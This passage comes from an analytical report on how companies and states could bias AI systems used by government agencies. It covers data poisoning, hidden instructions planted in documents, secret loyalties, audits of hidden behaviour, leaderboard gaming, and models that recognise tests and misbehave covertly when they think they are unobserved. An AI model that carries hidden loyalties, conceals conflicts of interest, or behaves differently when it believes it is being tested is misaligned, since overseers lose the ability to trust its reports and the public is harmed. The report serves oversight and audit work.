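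A shift of 2.6 points would still matter in an agency with 100,000 closely balanced cases a year, where it could change 2,600 of them. This assumes that a model that assigns a slightly higher probability to a flattering sentence also decides for the company slightly more often, which the experiment didn't test. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. The paper reports an attempt to teach models a negative stance on a topic by poisoning a tenth of the paired answers used in fine-tuning. The models learned to rank the poisoned answer higher in nearly all the training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new questions.

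Developers can make it harder to plant claims in training data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page over time to spot sudden additions. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. The rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims remained.

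Banerjee and Aarne consider broad bias the least worrying result of poisoning because standard evaluations should reveal it. This seems reasonable for political bias, which evaluators look for, but less so for a bias as narrow as a preference for one kiln design. They worry more about a hidden loyalty, although Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) judges that today's audits could probably catch one.

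### Text written for AI answers

Special interests can also try to influence an AI system after it has been trained. Many chatbots now search the web when someone asks a question and write their answer from what they find, so a company can try to influence the answer by rewriting its own web pages. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO), and it is mostly lawful. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that sell it and estimates the market at about $1 billion in 2025.

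Practitioners of generative engine optimisation (GEO) often claim that it raises visibility by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, traces the figure to an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2024). They gave a model five web pages and asked it to answer a question from them. When they added quotations to one page, its share of the answer, with earlier text counting for more, rose from 19.3% to 27.2%. The model was given that page, whereas on the open web a search engine would have to find it first. Martinez cites a larger test, with 171,003 documents, in which rewriting the body of a page made it harder to find and cut its final citations by about 6%.

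Other results are also discouraging for the sellers. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the methods were largely ineffective and that conventional work on search ranking did better. According to Martinez, only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area tested gave a significant gain. The gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method.

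Rewriting web pages to influence AI answers may work better in politics than in shopping. For *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) collected more than 17,000 web pages about the 2024 American presidential election and the 2026 Japanese lower-house election. They rewrote pages to favour a named party or candidate and measured how much of the AI answer then concerned that party or candidate. The rewriting often raised that share. Better organisation and arguments against the alternatives helped more than added statistics or quotations, roughly the reverse of what Aggarwal and colleagues found. Like them, Zhang and Xiao assumed that the search had already found the page, and they counted unfavourable mentions along with favourable ones.

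The source counts are more troubling than the rewriting. In the Japanese data, 25% to 44% of the chatbots' citations went to pages that parties, candidates and other interested publishers controlled. At most 3% went to government agencies and other independent institutions. An official who asks a chatbot for background on an industry could be reading a good deal of that industry's own material, even if no one has optimised it for chatbots.

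### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to influence chatbots by mass publishing is probably the Russian Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. Its more than 190 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network's likely audience was AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

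In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, according to a report reposted by the AI Incident Database. NewsGuard announced that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues object in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, worded some of them to slip past safety filters, and counted answers as repeating a false claim even when they mentioned it only to warn against it.

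Alyukov and colleagues' own audit found much less. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, asking each question four times in each country, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the link to support the claim. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions that no reputable outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is so scarce that a search returns whatever exists. They call their study preliminary, and it used only 13 questions on a single day.

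An investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue supports the void explanation, and Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points* (2025) presents the investigation in the same terms. Ridl's *Informational policy* also accepts this explanation, but notes that questions about NATO and peace talks brought up pro-Kremlin links far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. Mainstream outlets cover NATO widely, so scarcity of coverage is probably only part of the explanation.

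Results of audits in 2026 ranged from reassuring to alarming. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test of 30 questions built from recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and its headline said the chatbots "did surprisingly well". The think tank Demos studied a Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under EU sanctions. Miller, a co-author, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aim, and a further 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source. About 52% refuted the claims outright, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, argues that the questions were leading and that Demos didn't show that Russia had built the sites with AI in mind.

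The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, an October 2026 brief from the Global Disinformation Index. The Index chose subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but they did not always present it as true. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated the claim and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested claims.

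Most of the spread between 5% and 70% seems to come from which questions each auditor asked and what they counted as a failure. Chatbots handle famous falsehoods well but obscure ones badly, which is a problem for administration because it deals with obscure technical questions every day. A kiln operator who wants to fill the data void on kiln dust wouldn't need 3.6 million articles, and a dozen competent ones might be enough. This would also make grooming harder to distinguish from data voids, since a special interest can deliberately fill a gap or even create one.

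Blocking known sources is a limited defence. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda sites from their training data. When GDI blocked a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers for which those sites turned up fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference). Blocking also wouldn't stop a lawful trade association, because nobody would put one on such a list.

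### Documents in the case file

Martinez concludes that there is strong evidence that a document already in front of a model can change its answer, but weak evidence that rewriting a document helps anyone find it. The second point hardly matters for permit applications, because the agency has to read them, whereas a search engine has to find a web page before a chatbot can cite it.

In the experiments most similar to judging bids, a model picks among products based on their descriptions, and some of what sways it has nothing to do with merit. Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026), in 252,000 trials that Martinez reviews, found that a document's relevance to the question and its position among the documents most affected which source a model cited first. Recent dates and stated prices also helped, while formatting alone did little. An agency could address the effect of document order by shuffling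 the documents and running the case again.

Style is harder to deal with. Across the studies, an authoritative tone has only a weak and unstable effect, and fluent prose a weak to moderate one. Directness seems to matter more. Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models conflicting documents and found that the models favoured documents that directly addressed the question, often over those with scientific references or a neutral tone. A cement company's consultants know the statutory test and can answer it in its own words, while a neighbour who writes four angry pages about a child's asthma may never mention the test, even if the letter contains the most important fact in the file. Human officials have the same weakness, but some of them will phone the neighbour to find out more.

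Outsiders can also address text to the model itself, such as an instruction hidden in a document. Martinez describes two experiments with such text on commercial systems. Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) used it to move a product up about three places in a ranking. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) used it to raise the rate at which a system recommended a nonexistent camera from 34% to 59%. The companies have since changed their products, so these figures show that the weakness existed but not how large it is today.

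An agency needs a rule it can enforce to separate well-written bids from manipulated ones. Martinez proposes asking whether the facts remain true, whether anyone can verify the evidence, whether the document informs its reader instead of giving the model hidden commands, and whether it discloses the commercial interest behind it. Most agencies could put those conditions on an application form and penalise applicants who break them, whereas web publishers face nothing comparable.

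Technical defences also help. A system can keep its instructions separate from the documents it reads, compare independent sources, and log which document led to which finding. One method that checks documents against each other cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. Filters for suspicious wording are less dependable because some fluent rewrites get past them. A strict filter may also reject honest material from small organisations that describe themselves clumsily, which in a permit case would often be groups of residents.

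### From the laboratory to a working agency

None of these experiments tested a real application on a system that an agency uses. They probably exaggerate the danger in some respects, because an agency's model has further fine-tuning and standing instructions, an official may read the draft, and a company that invents a statistic in a filing risks more than a lower search ranking.

In other respects the experiments may understate the risk. Puerto and colleagues saw gains fall as competitors copied each other, but in many administrative cases only one side has the money to compete. Several bidders for a contract may cancel out each other's influence, whereas a permit usually has only one applicant. The same imbalance could arise when a model summarises public comments that one side has mass-produced.

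An agency could measure the effect of submitted documents on its own system fairly cheaply by taking old files, having someone rewrite the applicant's documents without changing the facts, and comparing the system's decisions on the two versions. It would need to run each version many times, since Martinez reports that on some systems between 9% and 28% of decisions changed between identical runs, even at the setting meant to reduce randomness. Giving the same pairs of files to experienced officials would show whether the rewriting affects the system's decisions more than theirs.

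That test would not detect a slant from training data, because the same slanted model would judge both versions of the file. The agency would have to compare the decisions with an outside benchmark or with a model trained on different text. Even then, it would struggle to show who was responsible for the slant. Auditors still disagree about whether the Pravda network was written for machines, even though it has a known sponsor and millions of pages to examine. A few dozen articles about kiln dust, all signed and most of them accurate, would give an investigator much less evidence.

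## Experiments on fine-tuning access and hidden loyalties

Planting text on the web gives a special interest only a weak hold on a model, partly because later fine-tuning can remove most of the effect, as Graf and colleagues found. Someone who controls the fine-tuning has a stronger hold, because they choose the examples and make their changes late enough that further training is unlikely to undo them.

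### What fine-tuning changes and who can do it

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters with far fewer examples than the original training used. An engineer might train the model on old permit applications paired with the decisions a good official would write, or have people rate the model's own drafts and train it to write more like the highly rated ones. This changes the model's tendencies without leaving a written rule. If most of the 10,000 old files in the cement example show engineers letting applicants supply missing dust measurements later, the model will tend to allow it too, and reading the system prompt won't reveal this.

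Several organisations can have this access to a single system. The developer fine-tunes the model before selling it, and the vendor may adapt it again for the agency. A contractor may pick the examples or rate the drafts. An agency with its own engineers can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Within each organisation, an employee with the right permissions could make a change without the employer knowing. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data, including data used after the main training run, the chief way to compromise a model. They list insiders and foreign states among the main threats. There seems to be no public record of who fine-tunes the models that government agencies use.

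Agencies influence human officials in a similar way, by choosing whom to hire and then training them. Selecting a model resembles hiring, and fine-tuning resembles the induction course. If a retired cement executive teaches the course, new permit engineers may pick up the industry's habits, but they know who taught them and work beside colleagues who trained elsewhere. A model can't be relied on to report what its fine-tuning contained, and its copies all received the same training.

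### Political judgements differ by developer

Developers shape their models' values quite openly, and some publish documents describing the behaviour they want. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) measured how much the resulting values differ between models. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. They then showed each model its own descriptions in new conversations and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". This avoided asking for opinions directly, which tends to produce answers that change with the question's wording.

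American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models, all answering in English, also differed from one another. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. The OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini.

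Language alone can't explain the differences among the American models, so the companies' own choices probably account for some of them. Those choices could include fine-tuning, but also the selection of training text. The models date from 2024, and Buyl and colleagues knew too little about how the companies built them to identify causes. They decline to call any model biased, because they doubt that a neutral position exists.

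That doubt makes capture hard to prove here, since Carpenter and Moss's test begins with a benchmark for the public interest. The effect may also be small in technical work. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the choice of model matters less in engineering than in law or politics. An agency might therefore worry less about a model that checks kiln emissions than about one that summarises comments on a disputed rule.

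### Models and the companies that made them

A commercial preference is easier to measure than a political one, because an experimenter can swap the company names. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the basic task, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its answers. The figure fell to 53%, close to chance, when the experimenters used the interface for software developers, which did not tell the model what it was.

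Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the system prompt to give GPT-4o an identity. When it was told that it was ChatGPT, its preference for GPT over Gemini returned, at 94%. When it was told that it was Gemini, the figure dropped to 0.2%, an almost total preference for Gemini. The models also favoured the companies and chief executives associated with them. Pairing words is very different from deciding a case, but Lehr and colleagues report similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology.

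More realistic requests produced smaller and less uniform effects. In one test from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models did not favour their own developer, and Gemini's answers were slightly unfavourable to Google. The models could reasonably have read the investor's question as being about that one company, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when the user only quoted a tweet that tagged it and asked about AI progress at any company.

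Another of their tests is closer to a request an agency might make. A user with an interesting job had an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to taking the new job when Anthropic had made the offer. An official who received either reading list would have no reason to suspect anything, because the papers were relevant and the summaries plausible.

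When the offer came from Anthropic, Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its responses. The other models almost never mentioned one, although some of them had no bias to disclose.

Betley and colleagues also had coding agents (AI systems that can open and edit files) pick the best of four answers to each of several questions. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models at random, so a fair judge would have picked each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked answers labelled as Claude's best older model 37% of the time and answers labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choices. On the general questions, telling the agents to load only the questions and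 answers removed the bias from both.

An agency could easily copy that remedy by removing bidders' names before a model compares their bids. A vaguer instruction to load whatever columns were needed for a fair assessment worked for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's, so deleting the names would be safer than asking the model to ignore them.

These results don't show which company's models are the most biased. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes it look worse than the others, and many of the effects were small. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such favouritism in a more technical task. Four models each wrote plans for defending a computer network, and the experimenters swapped the names on the plans before a panel of models scored them. On average, putting an evaluator's own name on a plan did not change its score.

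A model may still recognise its own style when no name is attached. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), models that screen job applicants prefer résumés they wrote themselves to ones people wrote, even after controlling for quality, and this preference is stronger in larger models. If the same holds for permit applications, a company that knows which model the agency uses could gain an edge by writing its application with that model, and the model's developer would gain customers.

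None of this amounts to capture, because no study shows that a developer intended the favouritism or chose to keep it. The risk is greatest when an agency drafts rules for AI companies using a model made by one of them. Even if nobody planned the favouritism, the agency would be taking research advice from a party with a stake in the result.

### A customer's interest against a sponsor's

Fine-tuning also affects how well a model resists later pressure from its operator. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such pressure on a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but left it free to recommend others. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the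 time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose circumstances suggested wealth and 49% of those whose circumstances suggested hardship. A model can therefore infer an applicant's wealth from incidental details and change its advice without anyone asking it to, even if the change may look considerate in this case.

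In another test, the customer asked for a particular flight that had no sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but when the models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they did not say it was sponsored 65% of the time on average. Laffont and Tirole's model gives reason to watch for this kind of omission.

The models differed most in the test with the most vulnerable customers. A person in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive, when "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the loans at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time. All ten received the same kind of instruction, so the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. A developer that wanted a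 more obliging model could presumably train one.

In an agency, the applicant would be in the customer's position and whoever runs the system in the booking company's. A written instruction to put the applicant first might not be enough. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, most favoured the customer more, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An agency would have to test the instruction on the model it uses.

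*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) is more encouraging. It repeated sponsorship experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the sponsor's advantage in every one, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Applicants usually can't type requests into an agency's system, but officials can, and they could require a table of every option and its cost before reading any recommendation.

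### What makes a loyalty hidden

Critics can find evidence of all the influences above in a published policy or by comparing products, but a hidden loyalty is designed to escape notice. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of an actor that nobody has disclosed to operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power. Kwon and colleagues argue that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones also need technical defences.

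Hidden loyalties vary in how widely they activate. A narrow one might affect only applications that mention a certain kiln design. A broad one would make the model consider in every case whether the favoured company could gain something.

They also vary in how freely the model chooses its actions. At one extreme, the model does one fixed thing, such as leaving dust measurements out of its findings. At the other, it works out for itself what would help the company most. It might approve the company's permit, raise difficult questions about a competitor's, and tone down a summary of health research for the officials writing next year's rules.

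Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone in this last way, though models may develop them in the near future. Such judgements go out of date quickly. This one also gives little reassurance about regulatory capture, because a cement company doesn't need a model that can scheme. A narrow loyalty with one fixed action would be very valuable to the company and harder to detect.

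### What auditors find with different kinds of access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of methods for finding hidden behaviour. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model does not admit to when asked directly. Several of these behaviours resemble capture. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. A third is giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally, much like an inspector who goes easy on one company.

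The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any of the ten was right. Even with this generous scoring, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model.

The three best tools raised the success rate considerably, to between 51.6% and 58.0%, by having a second AI model generate a wide variety of prompts. They also relied on techniques that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, such as writing the first words of the audited model's reply or having it continue plain text. When the auditor had to write the prompts for these techniques itself, it did no better than by chatting.

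Tools that read the model's internals, the numerical activity inside it while it works, were less useful than one might expect. On average, the five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, made little difference on another, and lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models most resistant to questioning. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Part of the problem was that some tools found the right evidence, but the auditor failed to work out what it meant or followed a false lead.

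In other experiments, examining a model's internals worked better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to admit that it knew the user's gender, but its internal activity contained a strong signal for "female". Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. An agency could make this comparison if it kept a copy of the model from before each round of fine-tuning.

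Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four teams found a hidden objective without knowing what it was beforehand. In a later exercise, auditors with only outside access could not identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

Training records may be more useful to an auditor than questioning a model or examining its internals. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside questioning largely missed a narrow loyalty, whereas inspecting the training data revealed it. One of the successes in *AuditBench* also suggests that training records are valuable. The auditor discovered the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by having it write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked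 for Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues interpret this as a trace of its training data, which an auditor with the training files could have read directly.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why extra questions are a poor substitute. Suppose a model favours a company only when the file mentions a kiln design that appears in one application in 10,000. An auditor who tests *n* randomly chosen applications has a 95% chance of including at least one with that design when

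1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.95

which gives *n* ≈ 30,000. All that work would probably produce a handful of slightly lenient letters at most, with nothing to make them stand out. An auditor who had seen the fine-tuning files, and had noticed how often the kiln design came up, could write a few dozen applications about it and have an answer the same day.

An agency negotiating an audit should therefore care more about what the auditor may see than about how many questions the auditor may ask. It is most useful to secure the fine-tuning data, the earlier copy of the model and the right to use more than a chat window. The *AuditBench* results suggest that access to the model's internals may not be enough. Access to training data also has limits. It depends on the vendor handing over the complete files, an auditor can easily miss a few suspicious examples among millions of harmless ones, and an auditor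 who relies on the vendor for work may not look very hard.

Unlike a general investigator, an agency knows who would benefit from a hidden loyalty. Kwon and colleagues see a specific beneficiary as a starting point for defenders, and in a permit office the possible beneficiaries are mostly the companies that apply. A list of suspects could also make newer methods practical. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one that fine-tunes the model on examples of a suspected behaviour and uses how the model learns as evidence. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must already suspect it to supply the examples. The method also needs fine-tuning access, which auditors may not get, and nobody yet knows how often it misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

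### How far the experiments apply to government

The models in these audits were modest in size. Lamerton and Roger's largest had 32 billion parameters, and the main *AuditBench* models had 70 billion. Researchers also deliberately built every behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues think such narrow additions may be easier to find than tendencies that spread through a model more gradually. However, their auditor was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

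No hidden loyalty in a government system has been publicly confirmed. The nearest known case in any deployed model is probably Grok's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, which xAI described as unintended. But the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such loyalty exists. The auditor in *AuditBench* knew that each model was hiding something and still failed nearly two times in three when it could only chat with the model, and government auditors wouldn't have that hint.

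## Studies of evaluation design: who writes the test and who pays for it

The auditors in *AuditBench* were looking for something wrong with a model, whereas an agency usually evaluates a system to decide whether it is good enough to buy or keep. Somebody has to decide what the evaluation measures, which cases it includes, what score counts as a pass, what the system is compared with, and which results the public sees. A special interest that influences these decisions can get the result it wants without altering the model.

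### How the choice of measure picks the winner

Suppose a welfare agency wants a system to screen benefit claims. It tests two candidates on 10,000 old claims, half from eligible people and half from ineligible ones. The figures are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people wrongly refused | 500 (10%) | 200 (4%) |
| Ineligible people wrongly approved | 200 (4%) | 650 (13%) |
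| Total errors | 700 | 850 |
| Penalty if a wrongful refusal counts double | 1,200 | 1,050 |

System A makes fewer errors, so it wins if the agency counts all errors equally. System B wins if the agency decides that refusing an eligible person is twice as bad as paying an ineligible one. If *w* is the weight of a wrongful refusal compared with a wrongful approval, A's penalty is 500*w* + 200 and B's is 200*w* + 650. A wins when *w* is below 1.5 and B wins when it is above, so whoever sets *w* can choose the vendor.

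There is no neutral value of *w*. A finance ministry might in good faith prefer 1, and a claimants' group might say that leaving a family without rent money is five times as bad as an overpayment. A vendor selling system A can avoid arguing about this in public by persuading the agency to use "overall accuracy", which implicitly sets *w* at 1.

The mix of test cases can have the same effect. If 8,000 of the 10,000 claims came from eligible people, A would make 880 errors and B only 580, so B would win even on plain accuracy. A pass mark that allowed no more than 5% wrongful approvals would disqualify B whatever the mix. The comparison group also matters, because both systems look better than clerks who make 1,000 errors, but neither looks better than clerks who make 600. If the agency publishes only A's accuracy of 93%, claimants won't learn that A turns away one eligible person in ten.

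Each of these choices can reasonably be defended, which makes this channel hard to police. A weight of 1, for instance, is not obviously against the public interest. But an agency can create the benchmark that Carpenter and Moss ask for by publishing the weight and the mix of cases before it knows who will bid. It would then at least need to explain any later change that favoured one bidder.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

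The fullest public dispute over test design in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's skill from who beat whom. A 17-point lead means visitors prefer the higher-scoring model about 52% of the time.

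*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions at once and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic labs in those months. The version on the leaderboard was not necessarily the one customers could use.

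Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is the model's true skill plus some random error, and the highest score probably belongs to a version with a lucky error. For *N* versions,

E[max(score₁, …, scoreₙ)] > E[score₁]  whenever *N* ≥ 2 and the scores contain some chance variation.

If each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the highest score among 27 identical versions would be roughly 20 points above their true level.

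Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, which had both been candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. LMArena points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because if noise can move a model past four competitors, a company that may submit many models and publish only the best score has an advantage over a company that submits one.

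LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replies that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it says fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It also says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test models under it if there is capacity.

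The two sides also disagree about what a leaderboard is for. LMArena argues that it is good to help a company find its best model. On this view, part of the gain from private testing is real, because the company has found the version that visitors like most. But a buyer may need something else, and a permit office has little use for a model just because people like it in short chats. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address selective publication, which he thought was the most interesting point.

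Access to the test questions was unequal as well. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result is weak evidence about the live site because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and a model judges the answers. The result is still a useful warning for agencies, whose own tests usually consist of a few hundred fixed cases.

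Most of the team behind the study worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, so the critics of the test had a stake in it too. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena has since promised that if a company tests more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has collected 2,000 new votes. It has not accepted Singh and colleagues' main demand, that it publish every score.

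An agency could adopt that demand more easily than a public website could, because it can require each bidder to submit one model, run the test itself, and then confirm the winner's score on new cases. Confirming the score removes the error due to luck, but it won't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to measure AI models. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly, and OpenAI gave it only shortly before announcing its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who the sponsor was.

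Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It receives all the problems, and the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint on the forum LessWrong, Epoch added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

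OpenAI has denied using the FrontierMath problems to guide the development of o1 or o3, and nobody has shown otherwise. In December 2024 it announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch's own test of the version released in April 2025 gave about 10%. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because the released version was different and used less computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But outsiders had to rely on the company's word. A company can also benefit from a test it has seen without training on it, for instance by choosing the version of its model that scores highest.

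The 50-problem holdout is a sensible remedy that would work for an agency. If the agency in the cement example drew its test cases from the old permit files that the vendor used for fine-tuning, the vendor would already have seen the answers. The agency should set aside a few hundred files before the vendor receives any, and keep ownership of the test so that it can give the cases to a second evaluator without the vendor's permission.

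### Models that recognise a test

Even a secret, well-weighted test may mislead if the model can tell that it is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. The models were better at recognising tests in which they acted as agents than tests in ordinary chat.

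There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (a British organisation that tests models for deception), trained two OpenAI models against covert rule-breaking. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they thought they were in a test and more if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

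Those measurements come from 2025 models, and there is little reason to expect stronger models to be worse at spotting a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes newer joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions during training (the grader is whatever assigns the training scores). If a vendor trains a benefits system against an agency's scoring rule, the choice of *w* could affect how the model behaves as well as which model wins.

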